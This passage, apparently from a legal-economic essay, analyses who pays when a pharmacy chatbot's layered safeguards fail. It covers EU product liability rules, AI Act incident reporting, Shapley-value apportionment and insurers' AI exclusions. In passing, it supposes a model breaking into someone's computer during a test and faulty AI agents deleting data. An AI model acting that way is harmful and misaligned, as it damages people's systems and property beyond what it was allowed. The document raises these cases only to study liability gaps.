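The court must also presume causation, the defect, or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but they are excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure. One example in the recitals is a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty is excessive but does not have to prove it. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

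How much the presumption matters depends on the country. Irish courts already decide civil claims on the balance of probabilities, while German judges must normally be much surer of a fact. Suppose a court treats the manager's removal of the second monitor as a defect in the chatbot. If that monitor would have had a 74 per cent chance of catching the reply, an Irish customer could win without the presumption, but a German customer might need it.

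If the chance was only 38 per cent, the customer would probably lose in both countries. The directive doesn't define "likely", and a court could conceivably read it to include chances below half. But that reading would make the manufacturer pay for harm that would probably have happened anyway.

### The empty desk as a defence

In the original pipeline, M's high threshold was probably a defect and the overdose was the kind of harm it would typically cause, so the court would presume that the defect caused the injury. M's vendor could try to rebut the presumption by proving that nobody was at the review desk.

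The customer could reply that the directive does not let a third party's act or omission reduce a manufacturer's liability. An empty desk is such an omission. However, this rule applies when the damage is "caused both by the defectiveness of a product" and by the third party. The vendor argues that M's defect was not a cause at all, since H would not have seen a flag.

The directive contains no test of causation that would settle this. A national court would have to choose between the answers lawyers have given about the rental car with bad brakes. It would have some reason to reject the vendor's argument, because the recitals base the third-party rule on consumer protection. But that rule applies only when harm has two causes, so it cannot by itself establish that there were two.

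The burden of proof may matter more in practice. The vendor would have to show that the desk was empty and that a flag would not have brought H back in time. If the rotas are missing or H's phone could have received alerts, the presumption may well stand.

The third-party rule avoids this difficulty when the safeguards are three independent backups. Each failure is then a but-for cause, so if M was defective, its vendor is liable for the whole loss, even though F was off and H also missed the reply.

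### One defendant can owe the whole loss

When two or more companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. Suppose the customer loses €100,000 and a court would assign 50 per cent of the responsibility to M's vendor, 30 per cent to the pharmacy and 20 per cent to the staffing company. The vendor and the pharmacy are liable under the directive, and the staffing company is liable for negligence under national law.

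| Situation | Customer recovers under the directive | Customer recovers if each pays only its share |
|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Staffing company cannot pay | €100,000 | €80,000 |
| M's vendor cannot pay | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| Only the pharmacy can pay | €100,000 | €30,000 |
| All can pay, but the court deducts 20% for the customer's fault | €80,000 | €80,000 |

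Joint and several liability under the directive covers only companies liable under it. Without the third-party rule, M's vendor and the pharmacy might therefore ask the court to deduct the staffing company's 20 per cent from what they owe.

Under these rules, if a court in *Benavides* had found Autopilot defective and a cause of the crash, Tesla would have been liable for the plaintiffs' full loss, not 33 per cent of it, despite McGee's negligence.

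A company that pays more than its share can seek money from the others under national law. A small software maker and the manufacturer that uses its component can agree in advance that the manufacturer will not seek money from the software maker. This agreement does not affect the customer's claim against the software maker.

A court may, however, reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was partly at fault. One example in the recitals is a person who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. The pharmacy might argue that the customer ignored the maximum dose printed on the packet, but that argument would be weaker if the chatbot had told the customer that the printed limit did not apply. A bystander such as Benavides would normally not be at fault, so the manufacturer would have no ground for a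 reduction.

### Losses outside the directive

The customer still has to prove the injury, identify a company that the directive makes liable, and establish the facts behind any presumption. The customer also has to sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

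The launch date may also cause arguments. If M reached the market in 2025, the old rules apply to it. An ordinary update does not change this, but under the recitals a substantial modification, including one that results from an AI system's continued learning, counts as a new launch. It will be hard to distinguish ordinary updates from substantial modifications in a cloud service that changes every week.

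Only people can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. If two faulty AI agents delete a family's photographs and a company's customer database, the family can claim the cost of restoring the photographs, but the company cannot claim for the database.

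The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who give an AI agent their bank login will bear any resulting losses. Someone whose agent sends money to the wrong account would have to rely on other law, such as contract or negligence.

### Which countries are ready

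EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey the law firm Reed Smith published less than four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress.

Germany has since adopted its law, which the Bundestag passed on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In Austria, consultation on a ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

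Delay matters because a directive does not normally create duties for private companies until a country passes a law to implement it. An Austrian customer could not sue M's vendor directly under the directive. Austrian courts would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive where the wording allows, and the customer might have a claim against the state for acting late.

The national laws will also differ somewhat, although the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Finland will deny manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, as the directive permits. Reed Smith found that Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower bar than "excessive difficulties" for presuming a defect or causation. The directive does not expressly allow a lower bar, so courts may have to decide whether the two countries can set one.

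### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The product rules do little for a customer whose complaint is that the pharmacy was careless in running someone else's product. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for negligence claims in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The proposal would have kept each country's negligence law and made some claims easier to prove. If a defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, a court could have presumed that this fault led to an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The court could have done so only if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output or failure, and further conditions applied to some systems and defendants.

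When M raises no flag, it fails to produce an output, so the presumption could have linked the vendor's careless choice of threshold to the missing flag. But the customer would still have had to prove that the missing flag caused the injury, so the problem of the empty desk would have remained. The proposal was also not meant to cover harm that followed from a person's own assessment when the AI had only given advice.

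The Commission withdrew the proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. Parliament debated the decision in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, argued that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, pointed out that when a phone charger explodes, we hold its manufacturer liable.

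Neither Kokalari's argument nor van Sparrentak's comparison with a charger quite addresses the gap. The AI Act lets regulators demand changes and impose fines, but those fines do not compensate victims. The charger comparison describes what the product directive already does for software that injures someone or damages their home.

The case for another law is stronger for harms that the product directive leaves out. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026) in the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that some members of Parliament see gaps in the protection of people and businesses when large companies' experiments cause harm. The product directive may not cover a model that breaks into someone's computer during a test, because the model may not yet be on the market or in commercial use. The directive does not cover a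 business's losses. A new proposal limited to tests, careless deployers and business victims would be easier to justify than the 2022 text.

### Reporting an incident before proving its cause

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 lists early warning and prompt correction among the aims of this reporting, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Like an NTSB investigation, a report can therefore help prevent further accidents without settling who must pay for the harm.

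The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm (reproduced in DLA Piper, 2025). The harm can be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Because the definition includes indirect causes, an injury can be reportable even if a person made the final decision, such as a doctor who relied on a system's wrong analysis.

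Providers must report an incident immediately once they reach the level of certainty in the table, even if they are not yet sure of the cause. The last column gives the longest they may take, counted from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident.

| Incident | Causal certainty required | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Death | A suspected link | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | No separate level stated | 2 days |
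| Other serious incidents | An established or reasonably likely link | 15 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. After reporting, it must investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. But an amending package, the AI omnibus, delayed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The delay appears to include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. If so, Article 73 already formally applies, but providers can argue that they have no high-risk system to report on until those later dates.

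This duty may not apply to the pharmacy's chatbot. A general shopping assistant is probably not high-risk. If its maker intends it to guide treatment, it may be a medical device, and injuries would be reported through the separate system for devices. In either case, the customer could still bring a product liability claim.

Software that ranks emergency calls is a clearer example, because the Act lists it as high-risk. Suppose that, once the rules apply, such a system gives a heart attack a low priority. The dispatcher accepts the ranking, the ambulance arrives late, and the caller dies. The software's provider learns of the death the next day and suspects that the ranking contributed. The provider must report the incident immediately, and no later than ten days after learning of the death.

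At that point nobody may know whether the low ranking came from a defect or from the caller's poor description of the symptoms, whether the dispatcher would have accepted a higher ranking, or whether an ambulance was free. Months later, a cardiologist might estimate that prompt treatment would have given the caller a 30 per cent chance of survival. That estimate could defeat the family's claim for the death, even if the court had first presumed causation because death is a typical result of a badly ranked emergency call. The provider would still have been right to report, because the same fault could delay help for another caller who would have a 90 per cent chance of survival with prompt treatment.

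The family could ask the court to order disclosure of the report, but it would be weak evidence of causation because the provider had to send it on mere suspicion. The unaltered software could be more useful, since an expert could run the same call through it again and see whether it still ranked a heart attack as a minor complaint. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

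## Rules for dividing one loss among several failed safeguards

When several companies are liable for the same harm, the EU directive leaves their final shares to national law. Suppose the loss is $600,000. A contractor runs F, a vendor runs M, and a staffing company employs H. F by itself could have stopped the reply, while M and H could have stopped it only together. All three firms breached a duty, and the court counts all three failures as causes.

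The simplest rule is to divide the loss equally, so each firm owes $200,000. The court needs only a list of the liable firms, but the result is easy to distort because it depends on how the court counts them. If two of the vendor's subsidiaries ran M together and the court counted them separately, there would be four shares and the vendor's group would owe half the loss.

Courts more often compare fault, as the jury did when it assigned Tesla 33 per cent. Suppose the vendor raised M's threshold to stop complaints about false alarms, although its own tests showed that M would then miss overdoses. A judge might think this three times as bad as either the contractor's forgetfulness or the pharmacist's absence. The vendor would then owe $360,000 and the others $120,000 each, so the contractor would pay a fifth of the loss although its filter could have prevented all of it.

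### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide a joint gain or cost in 1953. We start with all three safeguards working and let them fail one at a time, assigning the whole loss to the failure that first lets the reply through. We repeat this for every possible order of failure, and each safeguard's share is the average of the amounts assigned to it.

| Order of failure | Failure that lets the reply through |
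|---|---|
| F, M, H | M |
| F, H, M | H |
| M, F, H | F |
| M, H, F | F |
| H, F, M | F |
| H, M, F | F |

F's failure is pivotal in four of the six orders, and M's and H's failures are pivotal in one each. The contractor therefore owes $400,000, and the vendor and the staffing company owe $100,000 each.

The same calculation works without listing the orders. Let *v*(*S*) be the loss if only the failures in a group *S* had happened. With *n* parties and *s* failures in the group, the share of party *i* is the sum, over every group that includes *i*, of

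[(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

With three parties, the first bracket is 1/3 for a party alone, 1/6 for each pair and 1/3 for all three. F's failure adds $600,000 to the loss when M, H or both have also failed, so the contractor's share is $600,000 × (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3), or $400,000. M's failure adds $600,000 only when F alone has also failed, so the vendor's share is $600,000 × 1/6, or $100,000.

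The orders are imaginary, so it does not matter whether the desk was empty before M missed the reply. This avoids the dispute about which omission came first, but only by treating M and H alike from the start.

### Equal shares from different causes

In the pipeline with three independent backups, the reply gets through only at the last failure, and each safeguard fails last in two of the six possible orders. In the two-of-three vote, the reply gets through at the second failure, and each monitor fails second in two of the six orders. Each firm therefore owes $200,000 in both designs, even though every failure is a but-for cause in the pipeline and none is in the vote.

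Unequal shares can hide the same difference. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes a bridge that collapses under 16 units of weight. A train weighs 10 units, one wrongdoer has added 6, and two others have added 3 each. With the train on the bridge, either the 6 units or the two smaller weights together were enough to bring it down, so no wrongdoer's weight is a but-for cause. The Shapley value still assigns two-thirds of the loss to the person who added 6 units, the same fraction that the contractor owes for F. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the shares whether repairing F alone would have prevented the harm.

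### Ferey and Dehez's proposal

Ferey and Dehez propose the Shapley value for harms with several causes, including overdetermined ones. They object that the but-for test measures only what a failure adds when all the others have happened. In one of their examples, three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, where more than 75 units will kill the fish. One firm pours in 50 units and the others 30 each. As in the pharmacy, the harm requires one particular party and either of the others. The but-for test would make the largest polluter pay for everything, which they think is hardly fair. The Shapley value assigns two-thirds of the loss to the largest polluter and one-sixth to each of the other firms.

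Their main argument is that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the loss.
- Someone whose conduct never makes a difference, whatever the others do, pays nothing.
- Two parties whose conduct always makes the same difference pay the same.
- Dividing two losses separately gives the same totals as dividing them together.

The last condition matters if, for example, two firms destroy one fish farm, and one of those firms destroys a second farm together with a third firm. No firm's total payment should depend on whether the court hears the two cases together. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) proposes using the Shapley value to divide damages among companies that fixed prices together.

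Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) applies a fault-weighted version of the Shapley value to successive injuries. Its main example is *Webb v. Barclays Bank*, a 2001 English case. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The court put the loss from the fall at £53,945 and the further loss from the amputation at £112,008. The bank bore all of the first amount and a quarter of the second, £81,947 in total, and the hospital trust bore the remaining £84,006.

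Ferey and Dehez show that this is a weighted Shapley value, and that the Third Restatement's method gives the same kind of result. That method first separates the parts of the loss that different people caused, then divides each part according to responsibility. But the match is weak evidence for the theory, because with the first amount fixed, any division of the second would have matched some set of weights.

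The pharmacy's loss also reveals a conflict in Ferey and Dehez's approach. They call a division unobjectionable if no group of wrongdoers pays less than the damage it would have caused alone or more than the damage it added to everyone else's. M's failure added nothing to the damage from F's and H's failures, so the vendor should pay nothing by this standard. The staffing company should pay nothing for the same reason, which leaves the contractor with the full $600,000. In the vote, no division meets the standard at all. Ferey and Dehez notice this problem when they discuss two merged fires, but they still recommend the Shapley value there. A court that wants the vendor to pay $100,000 therefore has to rely on the four conditions and give up the idea that nobody should pay for more damage than they added.

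### Fault, missing data and extra failures

The unweighted Shapley value ignores how badly each party behaved, so the vendor that knowingly set a dangerous threshold owes as much as the company whose pharmacist wandered off. Adding weights for fault works for successive injuries but can backfire in a dependent chain.

The weighted version counts an order more heavily if the more blameworthy party fails last. With independent backups, the party that fails last bears the loss, so a heavier weight means a larger share. But M's failure is pivotal only if it comes after F's and before H's. If M has three times the weight of the others, it comes last more often, so its share falls from $100,000 to $90,000, while the staffing company's rises to $180,000.

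A cruder method is to multiply each party's Shapley share by its fault, then scale the results so they add up to the loss. That gives a ratio of 4 to 3 to 1. No theorem supports this method, but it at least makes the vendor pay more for behaving worse.

| Rule | Contractor (F) | Vendor (M) | Staffing company (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for causes only | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Equal shares | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
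| Fault in the ratio 1:3:1 | $120,000 | $360,000 | $120,000 |
| Shapley value | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Shapley value, weighted 1:3:1 | $330,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| Shapley shares multiplied by fault | $300,000 | $225,000 | $75,000 |

Scaling the degrees of responsibility that Audita computes would give yet another answer: $300,000, $150,000 and $150,000.

The Shapley value also makes one firm's payment depend on other firms' carelessness in ways that are hard to defend. If H had been at the desk, F's and M's failures would both have been necessary for the loss, and the contractor and the vendor would have owed $300,000 each. Because H was absent, the vendor owes $200,000 less and the contractor owes $100,000 more, although the contractor's conduct was no worse.

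The court also needs evidence of the loss that each possible group of parties would have caused. Three parties form seven possible groups, and ten form 1,023. The court observes only the group that actually failed and has to estimate the loss for the others. Successive injuries are easier because the court needs only the extra damage at each stage. For asbestos, which several companies may have supplied over many years, Ferey and Dehez suggest using epidemiological models of exposure and disease. For software, the court can work out most of the losses from the pharmacy's blocking rule, but someone still has to judge how a pharmacist would have responded to a flag.

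A court also has to decide which failures caused the loss before it calculates each party's share. If two faulty agents order the deletion of the same database, and either command would have been enough alone, each agent's operator pays half the loss under the Shapley value. That split is wrong if the first command had already deleted the database before the second one ran, because the second command then caused none of the loss.

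### When each firm can blame the other

Liability also affects how careful firms are before an accident. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) shows how the but-for test can give two firms too little reason to take care. Suppose each firm can avoid polluting a river at a cost of 49. Pollution from one firm kills fish worth 70, and pollution from both kills fish worth 100. Avoiding all the pollution is worthwhile because it costs 98 and saves fish worth 100.

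If both firms pollute, each is a but-for cause of only 30 of the damage, because the other would have caused 70 anyway. Paying 30 is cheaper than spending 49 on care, so neither firm has a reason to stop. Under the Shapley value, each pays the average of 70 and 30, which is 50, so both would rather spend the 49 on care. If both are already careful, neither gains by starting to pollute, even under the but-for test, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980. Lando and Schweizer add that the firms can also get stuck polluting.

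The firms responsible for M and H can get stuck in the same way when F's failure is nobody's fault. Suppose F misses one dangerous reply a year despite every reasonable precaution, and each miss costs a customer $600,000. Running M properly costs the vendor $100,000 a year, and staffing the desk costs the staffing company the same. If both are careless, each can say that the other's failure would have let the reply through anyway, so neither pays under the but-for test. Either firm would waste $100,000 a year by improving alone.

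If the court instead makes the two firms share the loss, each owes $300,000 and can avoid it by spending $100,000. Once the vendor spends that money, the staffing company is the only careless firm and owes the full $600,000, so it will staff the desk too. David Fischer observed that pairs of omissions like these are common in tort cases and hard to recognise.

Lando and Schweizer prove more generally that firms acting at the same time have the right incentives if careful firms pay nothing and the careless ones together cover the whole loss they caused. The NESS test and the Shapley value both meet this condition, and so would equal shares or shares by fault. To encourage care, then, it matters much more that M and H cannot both escape liability than how a court divides the loss between them.

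The model assumes that courts set the standard of care correctly, and it leaves out chance. When accidents are rare and the firms' lapses are unrelated, two lapses will seldom coincide, so each firm would expect to be the only one at fault. This reasoning applies less well here because a bad threshold and an unstaffed desk can both last for months, which makes them more likely to overlap.

Making every firm pay in full would also keep any of them from escaping liability, but it would collect more than the loss. With three independent backups, the payments would total $1.8 million, and the customer would receive three times the loss unless the state kept the excess. Economists have considered such rules because they make each firm face the full cost of its own carelessness. Ferey and Dehez think it would also be unfair to collect more from the wrongdoers than the harm they caused together.

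### Who bears the risk that someone cannot pay

Under several-only liability, Florida's rule in *Benavides*, each firm owes the customer only its own share. Under joint and several liability, a firm that pays more than its share can usually recover the excess from the others, which is called a right of contribution. If the customer collected $600,000 from M's vendor and the court divided the loss by Shapley value, the vendor could claim $400,000 from the contractor and $100,000 from the staffing company.

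Many American states have restricted or abolished joint and several liability, according to Justia's *Injury and Accident Law*, whereas the EU directive requires it. The difference is greatest when a liable party cannot pay its full share. Suppose the contractor has only $50,000, and the other two firms split any shortfall equally.

| Situation | Customer receives | Contractor pays | Vendor pays | Staffing company pays |
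|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | $600,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Contractor has $50,000, several-only | $250,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Contractor has $50,000, joint and several | $600,000 | $50,000 | $275,000 | $275,000 |

It seems better for a careless vendor to bear the shortfall than for an injured customer who did nothing wrong to bear it. It is less clear which rule makes firms more careful. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, compare the two rules for firms that dump waste in the same landfill. When all the firms can pay and are liable only if negligent, joint and several liability encourages care better. Under several-only liability, a careless firm pays for only part of the extra damage it does, because the court attributes the rest to a careful firm that owes nothing.

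When one firm has no money, the effect of joint and several liability on the other firm's care depends on that firm's assets. A rich firm takes more care because it has to cover the whole loss. A firm with moderate assets may take less, because if the joint bill would bankrupt it anyway, it pays nothing more for making the damage worse and behaves as if it had no money either. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a domino effect. For example, a vendor with $200,000 could pay a several-only bill of $100,000 but not a joint bill of $275,000.

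Firms can also limit their losses by exposing fewer assets to liability. M's vendor, for example, might run the monitor through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. *Comparisons of the Incentive for Insolvency under Different Legal Regimes* (Klee and Kornhauser, 2007) analyses a model in which greater potential liability leads firms to expose fewer assets, and both rules produce too many bankruptcies.

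Uncertainty in court makes joint and several liability harsher on minor wrongdoers. Kornhauser and Revesz imagine a loss of $100 and two defendants, one 25 per cent at fault and the other 75 per cent. The plaintiff has an independent 50 per cent chance of winning against each. The minor defendant pays $31.25 on average and the major one $43.75, because a defendant who loses alone pays the full $100. If the plaintiff would either beat both or lose to both, the averages would be $12.50 and $37.50. In the pharmacy's case, doubt about whether the overdose caused the injury affects every claim alike, but doubt about M's threshold affects only the claim against the vendor.

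Settlements can also shift the loss. Suppose the contractor settles for $150,000. Some courts subtract that payment from the claim, leaving $450,000 for the other two to pay. Others subtract the contractor's full $400,000 share, leaving only $200,000, so the customer loses the $250,000 difference between that share and the settlement.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Another approach puts the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose an alarm that warns the contractor when F is off would cost $1,000 a year, while a better threshold would cost $20,000 and a staffed desk $200,000, or $220,000 for M and H together. The contractor could then prevent an accident that happens because F is off most cheaply.

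That is a good reason to make the contractor install the alarm, but not to excuse the other firms from paying, because F will miss some replies even when it is on. If the contractor always paid, the vendor and the staffing company would have little reason to maintain the protection that the pharmacy bought for the replies F misses. The party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost may also differ from one reply to the next. For an unfamiliar drug name, using a pharmacist might cost less than another year of work on the filter.

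The pharmacy usually knows more about these costs than a court does, and it can settle in advance who will bear a loss.

### Moving the loss by contract

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. M's vendor might ask the pharmacy to indemnify it against customers' claims, and the pharmacy might ask the developer of the chatbot's underlying model for the same protection. These promises change who finally pays, but they do not normally stop an injured customer from suing a liable firm.

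Suppose the vendor owes $100,000 and the pharmacy has promised to indemnify it. The pharmacy then bears the loss, so the vendor has less reason to set M's threshold carefully. If the vendor instead indemnifies the pharmacy, but only up to a year's fees of $30,000, the pharmacy bears anything above that cap. Either contract would work better if the vendor bore losses from thresholds it chose and the pharmacy bore losses from thresholds it ordered.

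The pharmacy also has to check what an indemnity covers. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to protect business customers against certain copyright claims over AI output, but such a promise doesn't help when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. An indemnity from a firm with $50,000 is also worth at most $50,000 unless an insurer backs it.

### Insurers and AI exclusions

Insurers used to cover many AI losses without mentioning AI. For example, a policy for technology companies might cover a software error whether or not the software used machine learning. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

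In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted there, has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the new forms.

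An overdose is a bodily injury, and the forms define generative AI broadly enough to include a chatbot. The definition includes any system trained on data that can "create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. The definitions also do not distinguish a company's own AI tools from services it buys, according to the association's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The pharmacy could therefore lose its cover even if another company built the whole chatbot.

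The exclusion might even apply to the staffing company, which runs no AI. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, quotes it as excluding loss "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". An insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the chatbot's reply, and the staffing company could answer that it arose out of an unstaffed desk. The outcome would depend on the policy's wording, as it did in the British case about COVID-19 closures, so a failure could count as a cause in the customer's lawsuit and still not be covered by the insurance. American courts generally read unclear exclusions in favour of the policyholder.

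Carrier Management (2026) reports McMullin's view that some insurers may cover AI risk for an extra premium rather than exclude it, and that customers can influence this when they renew. It also describes a broader exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. Jones Day notes that cyber or property insurance may still pay for some business interruptions involving AI, but these payments would not compensate someone in hospital.

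These exclusions can leave a firm unable to pay. If the contractor's insurer refuses the claim, the contractor may have only its $50,000. Under several-only liability the customer would then lose $350,000, and under joint and several liability the vendor and the staffing company would have to pay that amount. Before connecting F, M and H, the pharmacy should ask each firm for a policy that expressly covers injuries from AI output, with a limit high enough for the whole loss.
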